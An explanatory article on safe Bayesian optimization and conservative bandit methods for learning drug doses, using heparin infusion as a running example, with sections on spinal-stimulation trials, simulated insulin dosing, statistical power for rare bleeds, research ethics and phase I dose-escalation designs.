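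A high aPTT means a higher risk of bleeding, so a heparin pump would instead start from the upper bound, uₜ(x), and add the change. The condition becomes uₜ(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ h, where h is now a ceiling.

SafeOpt chooses its next dose from two groups in the safe set. One group contains the doses that might still be the best. The other contains "expanders", doses where a good enough result would add at least one new dose to the safe set. SafeOpt gives whichever dose in either group has the widest gap between its bounds.

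Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which always picked the safe dose with the highest optimistic bound. In their simulations, it sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre doses at the edge of the safe set that led to better ones beyond. SafeOpt tests those doses, so some trials give a patient a dose that nobody expects to be the best. These are usually doses near the limit, which rules that favor uncertain doses tend to pick anyway.

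### An infusion-rate example

Suppose, with invented values, that a patient is receiving 18 units of heparin per kilogram per hour. The upper bound on the aPTT at that rate is 80 seconds, and the ceiling is 100. The designers assume that the aPTT rises by at most 10 seconds for each extra unit per kilogram per hour. The bound is 20 seconds below the ceiling, so the highest permitted rate is 18 + 20/10 = 20 units per kilogram per hour.

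If the pump tries 20 units and the results put the upper bound there at 88 seconds, the limit moves to 21.2. If the upper bound at 21.2 is 96 seconds, the limit moves only to 21.6. The steps shrink as the aPTT approaches the ceiling. More tests at the original rate can also raise the limit by narrowing the range of plausible values. An upper bound of 76 seconds instead of 80 at 18 units would have permitted 20.4 from the start.

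If the true slope is 15 seconds per unit, the aPTT at 20 units could reach 80 + 15 × 2, or 110 seconds, and the guarantee fails. The pump has then given an unsafe dose even though the software has no fault and every blood test is accurate. Assuming a slope of 40 would be safe in this case, but the first step would raise the rate only to 18.5 units.

Records of ordinary treatment may well understate the slope at higher doses, where heparin's clearance slows. If they showed that the aPTT rose by 8 seconds per unit between 14 and 18 units, a designer might add a margin and set the slope at 10, which could still be too low above 18 units. More generally, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating the slope requires trials that must already be safe. For heparin, the estimate would have to come from pharmacology or from patients who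 had received higher rates for other reasons.

### What the guarantee covers

SafeOpt's users choose a failure probability, δ, and a tolerance, ε. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements hold:

- In every trial, the true value of the safety measure at the chosen dose is at or above the threshold.
- After enough trials, the recommended dose is within ε of the best dose that SafeOpt could safely reach from its starting set.

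The proof needs several assumptions:

- The safety measure never changes faster than the Lipschitz constant allows.
- The dose-response curve has a "norm" below a known bound, B. The norm is a number that grows as the curve becomes larger or more jagged than the model expects.
- Measurement errors average zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and never exceed a known size.
- Every starting dose really is safe.
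- The bounds on each prediction are wide enough, according to a formula that depends on B and δ.

The second statement covers only doses that SafeOpt can safely reach. If a better dose lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find it. The number of trials in the proof also grows with the number of reachable doses, and at least quadruples when the tolerance is halved.

The failure probability δ covers unlucky measurement noise but not a wrong slope, so setting it to one in a million would not have protected the patient in the example. Even if every assumption holds, δ applies to only one run of the method. If a pump started a separate run for each of 1,000 patients with δ at 5%, the guarantee would allow an average of 50 patients to receive at least one unsafe dose.

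The required width of the bounds causes trouble in practice. SafeOpt sets them at √βₜ standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

βₜ = 2B + 300 × γₜ × log³(t/δ)

Here γₜ measures how much the model could learn from t trials. If B and γₜ are both 1 and δ is 5%, the bounds at the tenth trial are more than 200 standard deviations from the prediction. With bounds that wide, a pump would probably never leave its starting doses. With the same values and a noise level of 1, a later formula puts the bounds about 4 standard deviations from the prediction.

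Programmers have usually fixed the multiplier at 2, 3 or 4 instead of calculating it. Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a shortcut of this kind, which removes the mathematical guarantee. To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated curve, with a slope limit slightly above the true maximum. It made at least one unsafe choice in 2,862 of the runs.

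That failure rate comes from one randomly generated curve, so it doesn't predict how often a drug pump would fail. It does show that a correct slope limit is not enough if the bounds are too narrow.

Fiedler and colleagues' first remedy was to calculate the bounds properly with newer formulas, but these formulas still need a limit on the norm. A doctor has no obvious way to judge whether the norm of a patient's dose-response curve is below 5 or below 50. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm, nobody can currently ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

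Their second remedy, called LoSBO, bases safety only on the slope limit and a limit on measurement error. If the patient in the example had a measured aPTT of 75 seconds and the error could not exceed 5 seconds, the true value would be at most 80 and the highest permitted rate would again be 20. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that both limits are also unknown, and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

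For heparin, the slope limit at least has units that a pharmacologist can compare with patient records, so a bad assumption is easier to notice. Choosing a suitable limit can still be difficult.

### Tests in patients with spinal cord injuries

The main human evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord rather than drugs. The original SafeOpt paper used recordings from injured rats, covering 351 stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. The researchers fitted their model to these data and used them to compare algorithms. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule soon broke the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe region.

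Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, then developed StageOpt, which separates safety from benefit. In the first stage, it only extends the safe set, each time testing the most uncertain expander. In the second, it searches that set for the most beneficial setting. StageOpt can handle several safety measures, and a setting must pass all of them:

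Sₜ = all settings x′ that, for every safety measure i, satisfy ℓₜⁱ(x) − Lᵢ × d(x, x′) ≥ hᵢ for at least one x in Sₜ₋₁

Each safety measure has its own pessimistic bound, slope limit and threshold. The guarantee again holds with probability at least 1 − δ, under similar assumptions about slopes, norms and starting settings. In simulations, StageOpt extended the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. For a drug, however, the first stage would involve giving a patient a series of doses chosen only to gather information.

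The clinical experiment involved one patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who was relearning to grip. Over ten weeks, the team ran 564 trials with a 32-channel electrode. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, and the researchers systematically searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern.

StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its results were better than those of the physicians' best choice.

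This result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient, with no control group. If the 564 trials were independent, seeing no unsafe pattern would still be compatible with a true rate of about one unsafe pattern in 200 trials. The patient's performance may also have risen because of ten weeks of practice. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the patient's condition and response do not improve. The graph shows the physicians' best choice as a fixed line, so the comparison doesn't show how well the physicians would have done with 400 more attempts.

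SafeOpt is impractical for adjusting many settings at once. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried it on a simulated problem with 1,000 settings, where it could not extend the safe set at all. Their method, HdSafeBO, compresses the settings into fewer dimensions and searches near the best safe result so far.

The team tested it on a patient with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) who had a 16-contact electrode in the spine, aiming to activate one muscle group at a time. After trying 132 starting configurations based on clinical knowledge, they ran 504 more trials in a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. The team rated three of the recommended configurations as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though these caused no pain or physical damage.

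HdSafeBO has a much weaker safety rule than SafeOpt. It can admit a setting whose optimistic bound is safe, whereas SafeOpt requires the pessimistic bound to be safe. If the optimistic bound is one standard deviation above the prediction, a setting with an estimated 16% chance of being safe could pass. In the 1,000-setting simulation, about 81% of HdSafeBO's choices were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for the competing methods.

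Wei and colleagues explain that clinical knowledge had already restricted the choices in the human experiment, and that the method might make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem. Three sudden leg movements in 504 trials may be acceptable when staff can switch off the current immediately, but three heparin overdoses would not be.

### What a known direction of effect adds

The SafeOpt formula does not account for the fact that more heparin lengthens the aPTT. In the infusion example, the slope limit permits rates from 16 to 20 but not 10, because a change of 8 units could in theory add 80 seconds to the upper bound. A pump that followed the formula literally would therefore rule out cutting the infusion to 10 because the aPTT might become too long, even though less heparin shortens it.

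Knowing the direction of the drug's effect becomes more useful when the pump also has to prevent clots. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, had already extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints and tested it on a small four-rotor drone. Suppose the aPTT has a floor of 60 seconds as well as the ceiling of 100, and its lower bound at 18 units is 70. The floor then permits only rates from 17 to 19. If the pump's model includes the fact that a higher rate cannot shorten the aPTT, the floor no longer rules out higher rates and the permitted range becomes 17 to 20.

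In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) studied how an algorithm benefits from being given the direction in which a drug's effect changes with dose. Their method, M-SafeUCB, counts a dose as safe if its effect stays below a ceiling. For each type of patient, it finds the highest dose at which the upper bound on the effect meets the ceiling, then tests whichever of these doses has the most uncertain effect.

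If the effect never falls as the dose rises and a zero dose is safe for everyone, every safe dose is reachable, because no unsafe dose can lie between two safe ones. The algorithm also does not need to search for expanders, and the number of trials in its guarantee does not grow with the number of candidate settings. As before, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and requires a known bound on the norm.

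One of their tests simulated a clinical trial in which toxicity depended on dose and age:

toxicity = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × dose × age))

Dose ranged from 0 to 1 and rescaled age from 0 to 2, and toxicity had to stay at or below 0.9. By this formula, the highest safe dose is about 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. M-SafeUCB traced this boundary closely without choosing an unsafe point. SafeOpt also worked well with the right slope limit, but it could do considerably worse when the researchers set the limit too low. They fixed the multiplier for M-SafeUCB's bounds at 5, so the test shows good behaviour on this curve but doesn't demonstrate the formal guarantee.

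Two features of the simulation fit a hospital pump poorly. First, M-SafeUCB could choose which age to test next, but a pump has to treat whoever arrives. Losalka and Scarlett describe how to adapt the method for that. Second, M-SafeUCB maximises the effect within the safety limit. That suits some cancer drugs, whose benefit and toxicity rise together, but a heparin pump that did the same would push every patient's aPTT towards 100 seconds. Losalka and Scarlett suggest using the method to find the boundary of the safe doses, then a separate optimiser to find the best dose within it.

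The assumption that a zero dose is safe is also only half true for heparin, because it ignores the risk of clots.

### Simulated insulin boluses

Insulin provides the closest test of these methods on a drug, though only in simulation. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, used a slightly different way to stay within the safe set. Their algorithm chooses the dose x that minimises

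a(x) − τ × ln(ℓ(x))

The first term, a(x), is low for doses that look good or informative. The second term is a penalty that depends on ℓ(x), the pessimistic bound on how far the patient's lowest glucose reading after the meal will stay above 70 mg/dL. As ℓ(x) approaches zero, its logarithm goes to negative infinity and the penalty grows without limit. The constant τ sets how strongly the penalty affects doses for which ℓ(x) is well above zero.

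Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested the method on ten virtual adults who ate identical meals with 80 g of carbohydrate. Each started with a bolus of 0.5 units, and the algorithm could choose any dose up to 20 units. It observed glucose for six hours after each meal and had at most 15 meals to learn from. It found the best dose for all ten within five meals. Some sensor readings fell below 70 mg/dL because of noise, but the true glucose level never did.

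For the first virtual patient, the best dose was about 6 units, and the researchers used the same patient to show what less careful methods do:

| Method | Low glucose while learning |
|---|---|
| Scales each dose's score by its estimated chance of being safe | Far below the limit, at doses that would be fatal in a real patient |
| Similar penalty, but without the pessimistic bound | Severe at the second meal |
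| SafeOpt with several safety measures | No breach of the limit |
| Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's method | No breach of the limit |

The two safe methods performed almost identically. Both require the pessimistic bound to be safe, and this requirement seems to matter more than exactly how they enforce it.

The researchers describe the algorithm as starting with no prior knowledge of the patient. But it could safely move from 0.5 to about 6 units in a few meals only because its model assumed a fairly smooth response to insulin. The researchers set the model's assumptions in advance, and the virtual patients happened to satisfy them well enough, but a real patient with a steeper response might not.

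A follow-up paper, *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022), used more realistic meals. The ten virtual adults ate three meals a day of varying sizes for three weeks. The algorithm treated meal size and current glucose as "context", meaning facts that affect the right dose but that it cannot choose. It used results from one context to make predictions for similar ones. If no dose passed the safety check, the patient received the safe starting dose.

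Across roughly 630 meals, glucose fell just below 70 mg/dL five times, three in one virtual patient and two in another. It never fell below 54, the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia. The five cases were mild, but they broke the limit the method was supposed to enforce.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle name warfarin and heparin as other possible uses. They say a safe starting dose is easy to find because a patient can always receive none, but it is again doubtful that withholding the drug is safe for someone who already has a clot. A heparin pump would more sensibly start from the hospital's standard protocol.

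### Where drugs break the assumptions

The original SafeOpt paper assumes that one decision does not change the conditions for the next. An electrical pulse nearly meets this assumption because its direct effect ends soon after the current stops, but a dose of heparin is still acting when the pump sets the next dose.

Suppose the patient whose aPTT rises by 15 seconds per unit has an aPTT of 80 seconds when the pump raises the infusion from 18 to 20. If heparin's half-life is two hours and the aPTT follows the drug level, the aPTT will be 95 after two hours, 106 after six and eventually 110. A pump that tests at two hours would classify 20 as safe and, with its assumed slope of 10, permit 20.5. About an hour later, the patient would cross the ceiling even if the dose stayed at 20.

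Waiting longer before each test would reduce this error. Six hours was enough for the simulated insulin boluses, but warfarin would need days. Designers could instead treat the estimated amount of drug still active in the body as context, much as the insulin algorithm treated current glucose, though for heparin that estimate is uncertain.

For a bolus, a six-hour test can come too late to detect an overdose in a patient who clears heparin quickly. SafeOpt could correctly calculate that the six-hour aPTT would stay below 100 and permit a very large bolus, even though the level in the first hours was dangerous. The insulin simulation avoided this because its safety measure was the lowest reading from a continuous sensor. For heparin, the designers would need early blood tests or a cautious estimate of the peak.

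A patient's response to a drug can also change during treatment. Suppose a patient's kidneys begin to fail on the fourth day, and a rate that used to give an aPTT of 80 now gives 105. In the original SafeOpt, the safe set can only grow, because new results can narrow the range of plausible values for each rate but never widen it. Old results would therefore keep the rate in the safe set after it had become unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues relax this rule in a more practical version of the algorithm. A heparin pump would need to go further by discarding old results and shrinking the safe set whenever the patient's condition changed.

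SafeOpt limits the true value of a single curve. If the pump pools results across patients, that curve is their average, so the guarantee doesn't cover each individual. Suppose the average aPTT at some rate is 90 seconds and individual patients vary around it with a standard deviation of 15. The average is below the limit of 100, but about a quarter of patients would exceed that limit. Including weight or kidney function as context would help to the extent that those factors explain the differences between patients.

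Finally, the guarantee covers only what the pump measures, so a dose that keeps aPTT within its limits may still cause bleeding. StageOpt and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues can also set limits on other measurements, such as blood pressure or haemoglobin, but each must change early enough to warn of serious harm. A bleed inside the skull may give no such warning, in which case the pump cannot safely approach the dose that would cause it, even in small steps.

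## How much learning speed patient safety costs

A device that raises doses in small, well-tested steps protects its patients while it learns, but it takes longer to find a better dose. Until it finds one, all its patients receive treatment that could have been better.

Suppose a hospital gives heparin to 500 patients a year, and 5% of them have another clot. A better dosing policy would cut that to 4%, so each year of delay in finding it means five more patients have another clot. A pump could find the policy a year sooner by experimenting aggressively on 100 patients, but major bleeding among them would rise from 3% to 8%. The five additional bleeds would equal the number of clots prevented, and a bleed inside the skull usually does more harm than a clot in the leg. In practice, the numbers of clots prevented and bleeds caused are both uncertain.

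### What slow anticoagulation costs

Randomised trials give the best evidence that speed matters, because patients are assigned to faster or slower treatment at random. The standard weight-based heparin doses come from one such trial, *The weight-based heparin dosing nomogram compared with a "standard care" nomogram* (1993). Within 24 hours, 60 of 62 patients (97%) on weight-based doses had passed the lower limit of the therapeutic range, compared with 37 of 48 (77%) on fixed doses. The weight-based group also had far fewer recurrent clots, and the trial's only major bleed was in the fixed-dose group.

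The trial compared whole protocols, so faster anticoagulation may not explain all of the difference. He and Mintz also cite research in which weight-based dosing did not keep patients in range significantly better than fixed doses did.

Observational studies show how far ordinary treatment falls short, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Ifergan, Loutati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of time in therapeutic range (TTR) within the first 72 h*, followed 203 patients at a Jerusalem hospital who had a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Staff adjusted heparin doses by a standard protocol. Over the first 72 hours, patients' clotting times were within the hospital's target range of 60 to 85 seconds for an average of only 24.6% of the time, below it for 56.9% and above it for 18.5%.

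The nine patients who died within 30 days averaged 9.5% of the time in range, compared with 25.3% for the rest. Those who died within a year averaged 12.9%, and those who survived averaged 25.6%. But after the researchers adjusted for age, cancer and albumin (a blood protein that often falls in serious illness), time in range no longer clearly predicted death within a year.

The study had too few deaths to settle whether time in range affects mortality. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.986 for each percentage point, with an interval from 0.959 to 1.014. Over 20 percentage points, that interval stretches from 57% lower odds of death to 32% higher. Illness may also cause poor control. Ifergan and colleagues note that critically ill patients often have high levels of clotting proteins that make heparin less effective, so the sickest patients may respond poorly to heparin and die for other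 reasons.

Other studies of pulmonary embolism have the same weakness. Smith, Geske and colleagues (2010), in *Early Anticoagulation is Associated with Reduced Mortality for Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, studied 400 patients and found that 5.6% of those who reached the therapeutic range within 24 hours died within 30 days, compared with 14.8% of those who took longer. Riaz, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Early Anticoagulation Therapy in Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, found that 7.3% of patients who started treatment early died in hospital, compared with 17.0% of those who started late. The late group had lower blood pressure and blood oxygen on arrival. After adjustment, their odds of death were still 2.45 times those of the early group, but the listed adjustment factors do not include oxygen level. The paper also gives two different cutoffs for "delayed" treatment, two hours and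 four hours.

Much of this evidence concerns when treatment starts. A learning pump that began with the standard protocol would start treatment as promptly as a nurse does. If it learned slowly, its patients would therefore miss only the added benefit of a better protocol, which nobody has measured in patients.

More time in range may also bring less benefit than designers hope. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* reports that patients who took longer to reach the range had more recurrent clots in some studies but not in others. The link between time in range and bleeding is weaker still. In the trial mentioned earlier, *Optimal therapeutic level of heparin therapy in patients with venous thrombosis* (1992), patients with aPTT results above the range bled no more often than the rest. But the trial had only 199 patients, so the true bleeding rate could still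 have been nearly five percentage points higher in those with high results.

### Staying close to the standard treatment

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose the best dose would put 60% of test results in range, but a pump chooses a dose that puts only 50% in range. Each such choice adds 0.1 to the pump's regret, so a hundred of them lead to ten fewer in-range results on average.

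Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied learners that must stay close to the performance of a default option. Their example is a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. For a heparin pump, the default would be the standard dose. The constraint is:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, after every decision t

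Here μ(1) is the average reward of the option chosen in the first decision, and so on. μ₀ is the default's average reward, and α is the share of it that the learner is allowed to lose.

The learner's budget is the reward it has earned beyond this minimum. Suppose the standard dose puts half of results in range and α is 10%. Each standard dose then adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried dose might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the pump must give nine standard doses before it can try a new one. If α is 2%, it must give 49. Good results raise the pessimistic estimate for the new dose, so each further trial uses less of the budget.

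The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks an option by the upper confidence bound. It then checks that the budget would stay positive even on pessimistic estimates, and gives the default if it would not. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its regret is at most of the order of

√(n × K × L) + K × L / (α × μ₀)

where n is the number of decisions, K is the number of alternatives to the default and L grows very slowly with n. The first term is the usual regret of an unconstrained learner, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles that price. A simpler strategy, which builds up a large budget before it explores at all, multiplies the whole regret instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an added cost of roughly this form.

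These formulas show how the extra regret grows, but not how large it would be in a hospital. Wu and colleagues tested five options with average rewards of 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best and 0.4 for the other three. With α at 10% and 10,000 decisions, the detailed version of their bound allows about 5,400 of extra regret, while always choosing the default would give a total regret of only 1,000. In simulations, the algorithm's regret was much lower than the bound, and it eventually performed almost as well as the unconstrained version.

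The main weakness for patients is that the pump keeps a single budget for all of them. In the example, 1,000 standard doses build up a budget of 50 in-range results. The pump could then give 111 untried doses in a row without breaking the constraint, even if all of them failed. The failures would affect different patients from those whose standard doses built up the budget.

Two papers tighten the rule. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to every decision separately, so the learner cannot offset a bad decision with earlier good ones. *Safety by Design* (2026), which gives dose selection as an example, limits the harm that actually occurs instead of its average. A limit on the average would treat two doses alike if both produced an average aPTT of 85 seconds, even if one had a standard deviation of 5 seconds and the other 15. If results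 follow a bell curve, the first dose would push aPTT above 100 seconds in about 0.1% of patients and the second in about 16%.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that it is impossible to guarantee that the rewards a learner actually collects will never fall below the default's. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) describes a related result for bandit learners. If a learner's total loss against a fixed default must stay below a constant however long it runs, its regret against some other option can grow in proportion to time, which means it may never learn to use a better dose.

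Learning safely is difficult because a pump records only the result of the dose it gives, not what a different dose would have done for the same patient at the same moment. According to Wu and colleagues, a learner with the results of every option could hold its loss relative to the default at a constant level while giving up almost nothing.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) presents a way round part of this problem for systems that show people two options and ask which they prefer. The baseline constraint counts only the better of the two options, so the system can show an experimental option beside the trusted one. In simulations, the paper's methods met this constraint in every round, while unconstrained versions broke it early on in nearly all settings. A dosing device cannot pair options this way, because a patient cannot take two doses and experience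 only the effects of the better one.

### How much one patient can teach a pump

With four aPTT tests a day, a heparin pump would need 75 to 100 days to collect 300 to 400 observations, roughly the number StageOpt needed in the spinal stimulation experiment. Alsayegh, Al-Rasheed and colleagues (2009), in *Heparin Anticoagulation Responsiveness in a Coronary Care Unit*, followed 146 patients in Kuwait whose heparin courses lasted 3.64 days on average and 15 days at most. At four tests a day, an average course would yield about 15 results and the longest 60, so the pump would need 21 to 28 patients with average-length courses to collect 300 to 400.

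The comparison is rough, because the electrode had far more possible settings than a heparin infusion. The simulated insulin algorithm needed at most five meals per patient, but it started with a model that suited those patients. A heparin pump would also have to start with knowledge from pharmacology or other patients. He and Mintz prove that the doses from their method approach the best possible as test results accumulate, but this guarantee is of little use to a patient who will have only 15 results in all.

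Prior knowledge helps most with familiar doses. Suppose that at the standard infusion rate, patients' true aPTTs average 80 seconds with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and that test error has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The best estimate for a new patient combines that average with the patient's own results, which get 69% of the weight after one test and 90% after four. A day of treatment is therefore enough to learn a good deal about one patient at one rate, but it gives no direct evidence about a rate that nobody has tried.

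Pooling could supply that evidence, but only if the patients are alike in the ways that affect dosing. In Jerusalem, women spent 22.5% of the time above the range, compared with 13.4% for men. In Kuwait, 55.3% of women were below the range after six hours, compared with 34.7% of men. Both findings may be right, because the protocols, illnesses and laboratories differed. A pump that learned from Jerusalem's patients that women are more sensitive to heparin could underdose women in Kuwait.

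### Choosing doses for their information

Some control systems value an action for both its immediate effect and what it reveals. Engineers call this dual control. The ideal version solves an equation like this one:

V(b) = the maximum, over possible doses, of [expected reward now + expected V(b′)]

The belief b is the system's current estimate of the patient's condition, and b′ is its estimate after the next test. V is the expected total reward from then on. An informative dose can score well because it leads to a belief that allows better doses later.

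In an invented example, a patient is equally likely to clear heparin quickly or slowly. A high infusion rate keeps only a patient who clears it quickly in range, and a low rate keeps only a patient who clears it slowly in range. A middle rate puts either kind of patient in range at 60% of tests, so its results can't be used to tell which kind the patient is. Each in-range result earns one point.

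| Tests remaining | Middle rate throughout | High rate first, then the right rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 14.5 |

With one test left, the pump has no time to use the information, so the middle rate is better. With more time, it should accept a slightly worse first result to get that information. But the high rate would overdose a patient who clears the drug slowly. If an overdose loses three points, the last total in the right-hand column falls to 13. Starting with the low rate reveals just as much and still earns 14.5 points if a brief underdose carries no extra penalty. A dual controller that properly counted the harms of overdosing and underdosing would compare them before choosing between the high and low rates.

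He and Mintz note that the exact calculation, which tracks every possible belief, is often too much for a computer even when the drug's behaviour is known, and in heparin patients that behaviour is not known. Practical systems therefore use shortcuts. Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model*, built a two-loop controller for Parkinson's disease. A fast inner loop delivers electrical pulses in response to brain rhythms, and a slow outer loop adjusts the inner loop's settings.

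The outer loop uses a version of the upper confidence bound, adapted to seek low levels of an abnormal rhythm. Grado and colleagues set the uncertainty bonus below the level their mathematical guarantee required, because they expected patients to tolerate little exploration. The controller worked well on a simulated brain. However, the bonus only approximates the value of information, because it does not depend on how much treatment time remains.

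The designers of a pump would also have to decide which patients' future results to include in V. If V covers only the current patient, an exploratory dose must help that patient enough during treatment to make up for any harm it does. If V covers everyone the pump will ever treat, a dose that loses the current patient one in-range result but gains each later patient 0.01 makes up the loss after 100 patients. Over 10,000 patients, the same gain would total 100 in-range results, which would justify doing the first patient a great deal of harm.

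### Why rare harms take so long to find

Blood test results arrive every few hours, but major bleeds are rare. Suppose a pump treats 300 patients with a new policy and none has a major bleed. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. Researchers in the 1993 trial called their weight-based protocol safe after none of about 62 patients had a major bleed, which is compatible with a rate of nearly 5%.

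Comparing two policies takes even more patients. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the bleeding rates under the two policies. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Major bleeding rises from 2% to | Patients needed in each group |
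|---|---|
| 3% | about 3,820 |
| 4% | about 1,140 |
| 6% | about 370 |
| 10% | about 135 |

A hospital with 500 heparin patients a year would need more than four years to detect a doubling in the rate of major bleeds from 2% to 4%. By then, the 1,140 patients on the worse policy would have had about 23 extra major bleeds. Checking the results at intervals could end the comparison sooner if the harm were large, but the stopping rule must account for the extra chance of a false alarm at each check.

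The calculation also assumes that each group receives one fixed policy. If a continuously learning pump changes its policy every week, no version might ever treat as many as 1,140 patients. A harmful version could be replaced after treating only a few dozen, and its bleeds would be hidden in the average across versions. Monitoring after release has to account for this, which is one reason to update a device in occasional, clearly marked versions.

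### Who bears the risk

Pooling data across patients speeds up learning, but it exposes early patients to risks for the benefit of later ones. Ethicists disagree about when that is acceptable.

The strictest view puts the current patient first. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, the search for knowledge must never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people in a study. By that rule, a pump could explore only doses that were reasonable choices for the patient receiving them.

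The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that doctors may assign treatments at random when experts genuinely disagree about which is better, a state he called clinical equipoise. Equipoise might justify comparing infusions of 18 and 20 units per kilogram per hour, but not giving a bolus of 250 units per kilogram on a general ward, because no expert believes that the bolus might be better. A learning algorithm may be very uncertain about that dose, but only because it lacks knowledge that any pharmacologist has.

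Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected equipoise as a standard in 2003. They argued that research has a different purpose from treatment, so participants may accept some risk to benefit others if the study is valuable and does not exploit them. Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued in 2013 that patients have a duty to contribute to learning, since their care depends on what doctors learned from earlier patients.

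That duty is easiest to defend when the added risk is tiny. Patient 501 may owe later patients the use of a medical record, but accepting a risk of bleeding into the brain is much more to ask. One reply is to ask what people would accept before they knew their place in the queue. Suppose exploration adds two percentage points to the risk of a major bleed for the first 100 patients and removes half a point for the next 10,000. It causes two bleeds and prevents 50, so someone with an equal chance of being any of those patients should agree to it. But the first patient knows that the benefit will go to others.

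Consent would resolve much of this objection, but it is hard to obtain for a heparin pump. Many patients are too ill to decide, treatment must start within hours, and nobody can list in advance the doses the algorithm will choose. A hospital could instead ask patients to accept stated limits, such as a maximum bolus and a maximum deviation from the standard infusion rate. It would also have to tell them that some doses might mainly help later patients, and offer the standard protocol to anyone who refused.

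US rules allow some emergency research without consent, but only if, among other conditions, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. A trial of a learning heparin pump would have difficulty qualifying because heparin already has a workable protocol.

### How phase I trials raise a dose

Early participants in phase I trials, the first tests of a new drug in people, already bear risk for the benefit of later patients. In cancer research, these trials usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, which Losalka and Scarlett describe as the dose with the most toxicity that the trial permits. Participants give consent, and many have no effective treatment left. Heparin patients do have an effective treatment, so a heparin study could justify less risk.

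The traditional method is the 3+3 design. Three patients receive a low dose, and staff watch them for a set period, often several weeks. If none has a predefined serious side effect, the next three patients receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them is affected. Escalation stops if two or more patients at any dose are affected, and researchers normally recommend the next lower dose.

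The rules are easy to follow, but they make poor use of the data because each decision depends only on results at the current dose. They also set no explicit target for the rate of harm. At a dose that harms 30% of patients, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.7³, or 49%.

In the continual reassessment method, statisticians begin with a model of how toxicity rises with dose and update it after each patient or group, using all the results so far. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated risk of toxicity is closest to a target, such as 25%. Under escalation with overdose control, which adds a safety limit, they receive the highest dose that has no more than a set probability, often 25%, of exceeding the target risk.

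A small invented trial shows how the three designs differ. Before it starts, the researchers consider three toxicity curves equally likely:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Steep | 10% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The first three patients receive dose 1 and none has a serious side effect. The chance of that result is 94% under the mild curve, 86% under the moderate one and 73% under the steep one. Dividing each figure by their total gives the curves new probabilities of 37%, 34% and 29%. The estimated toxicity of dose 3 is then 0.37 × 10% + 0.34 × 25% + 0.29 × 45%, or about 25%, which is the target. But there is a 29% chance that the steep curve is right and dose 3 is too toxic.

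Dose 2 comes next in this trial. One of the first three patients on it has a serious side effect, and then none of the next three does. The designs would make these choices along the way:

| Results so far | 3+3 | Continual reassessment | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 1: 0 of 3 affected | Dose 2 | Dose 3 (estimated toxicity 25%) | Dose 2 (29% chance that dose 3 is too toxic) |
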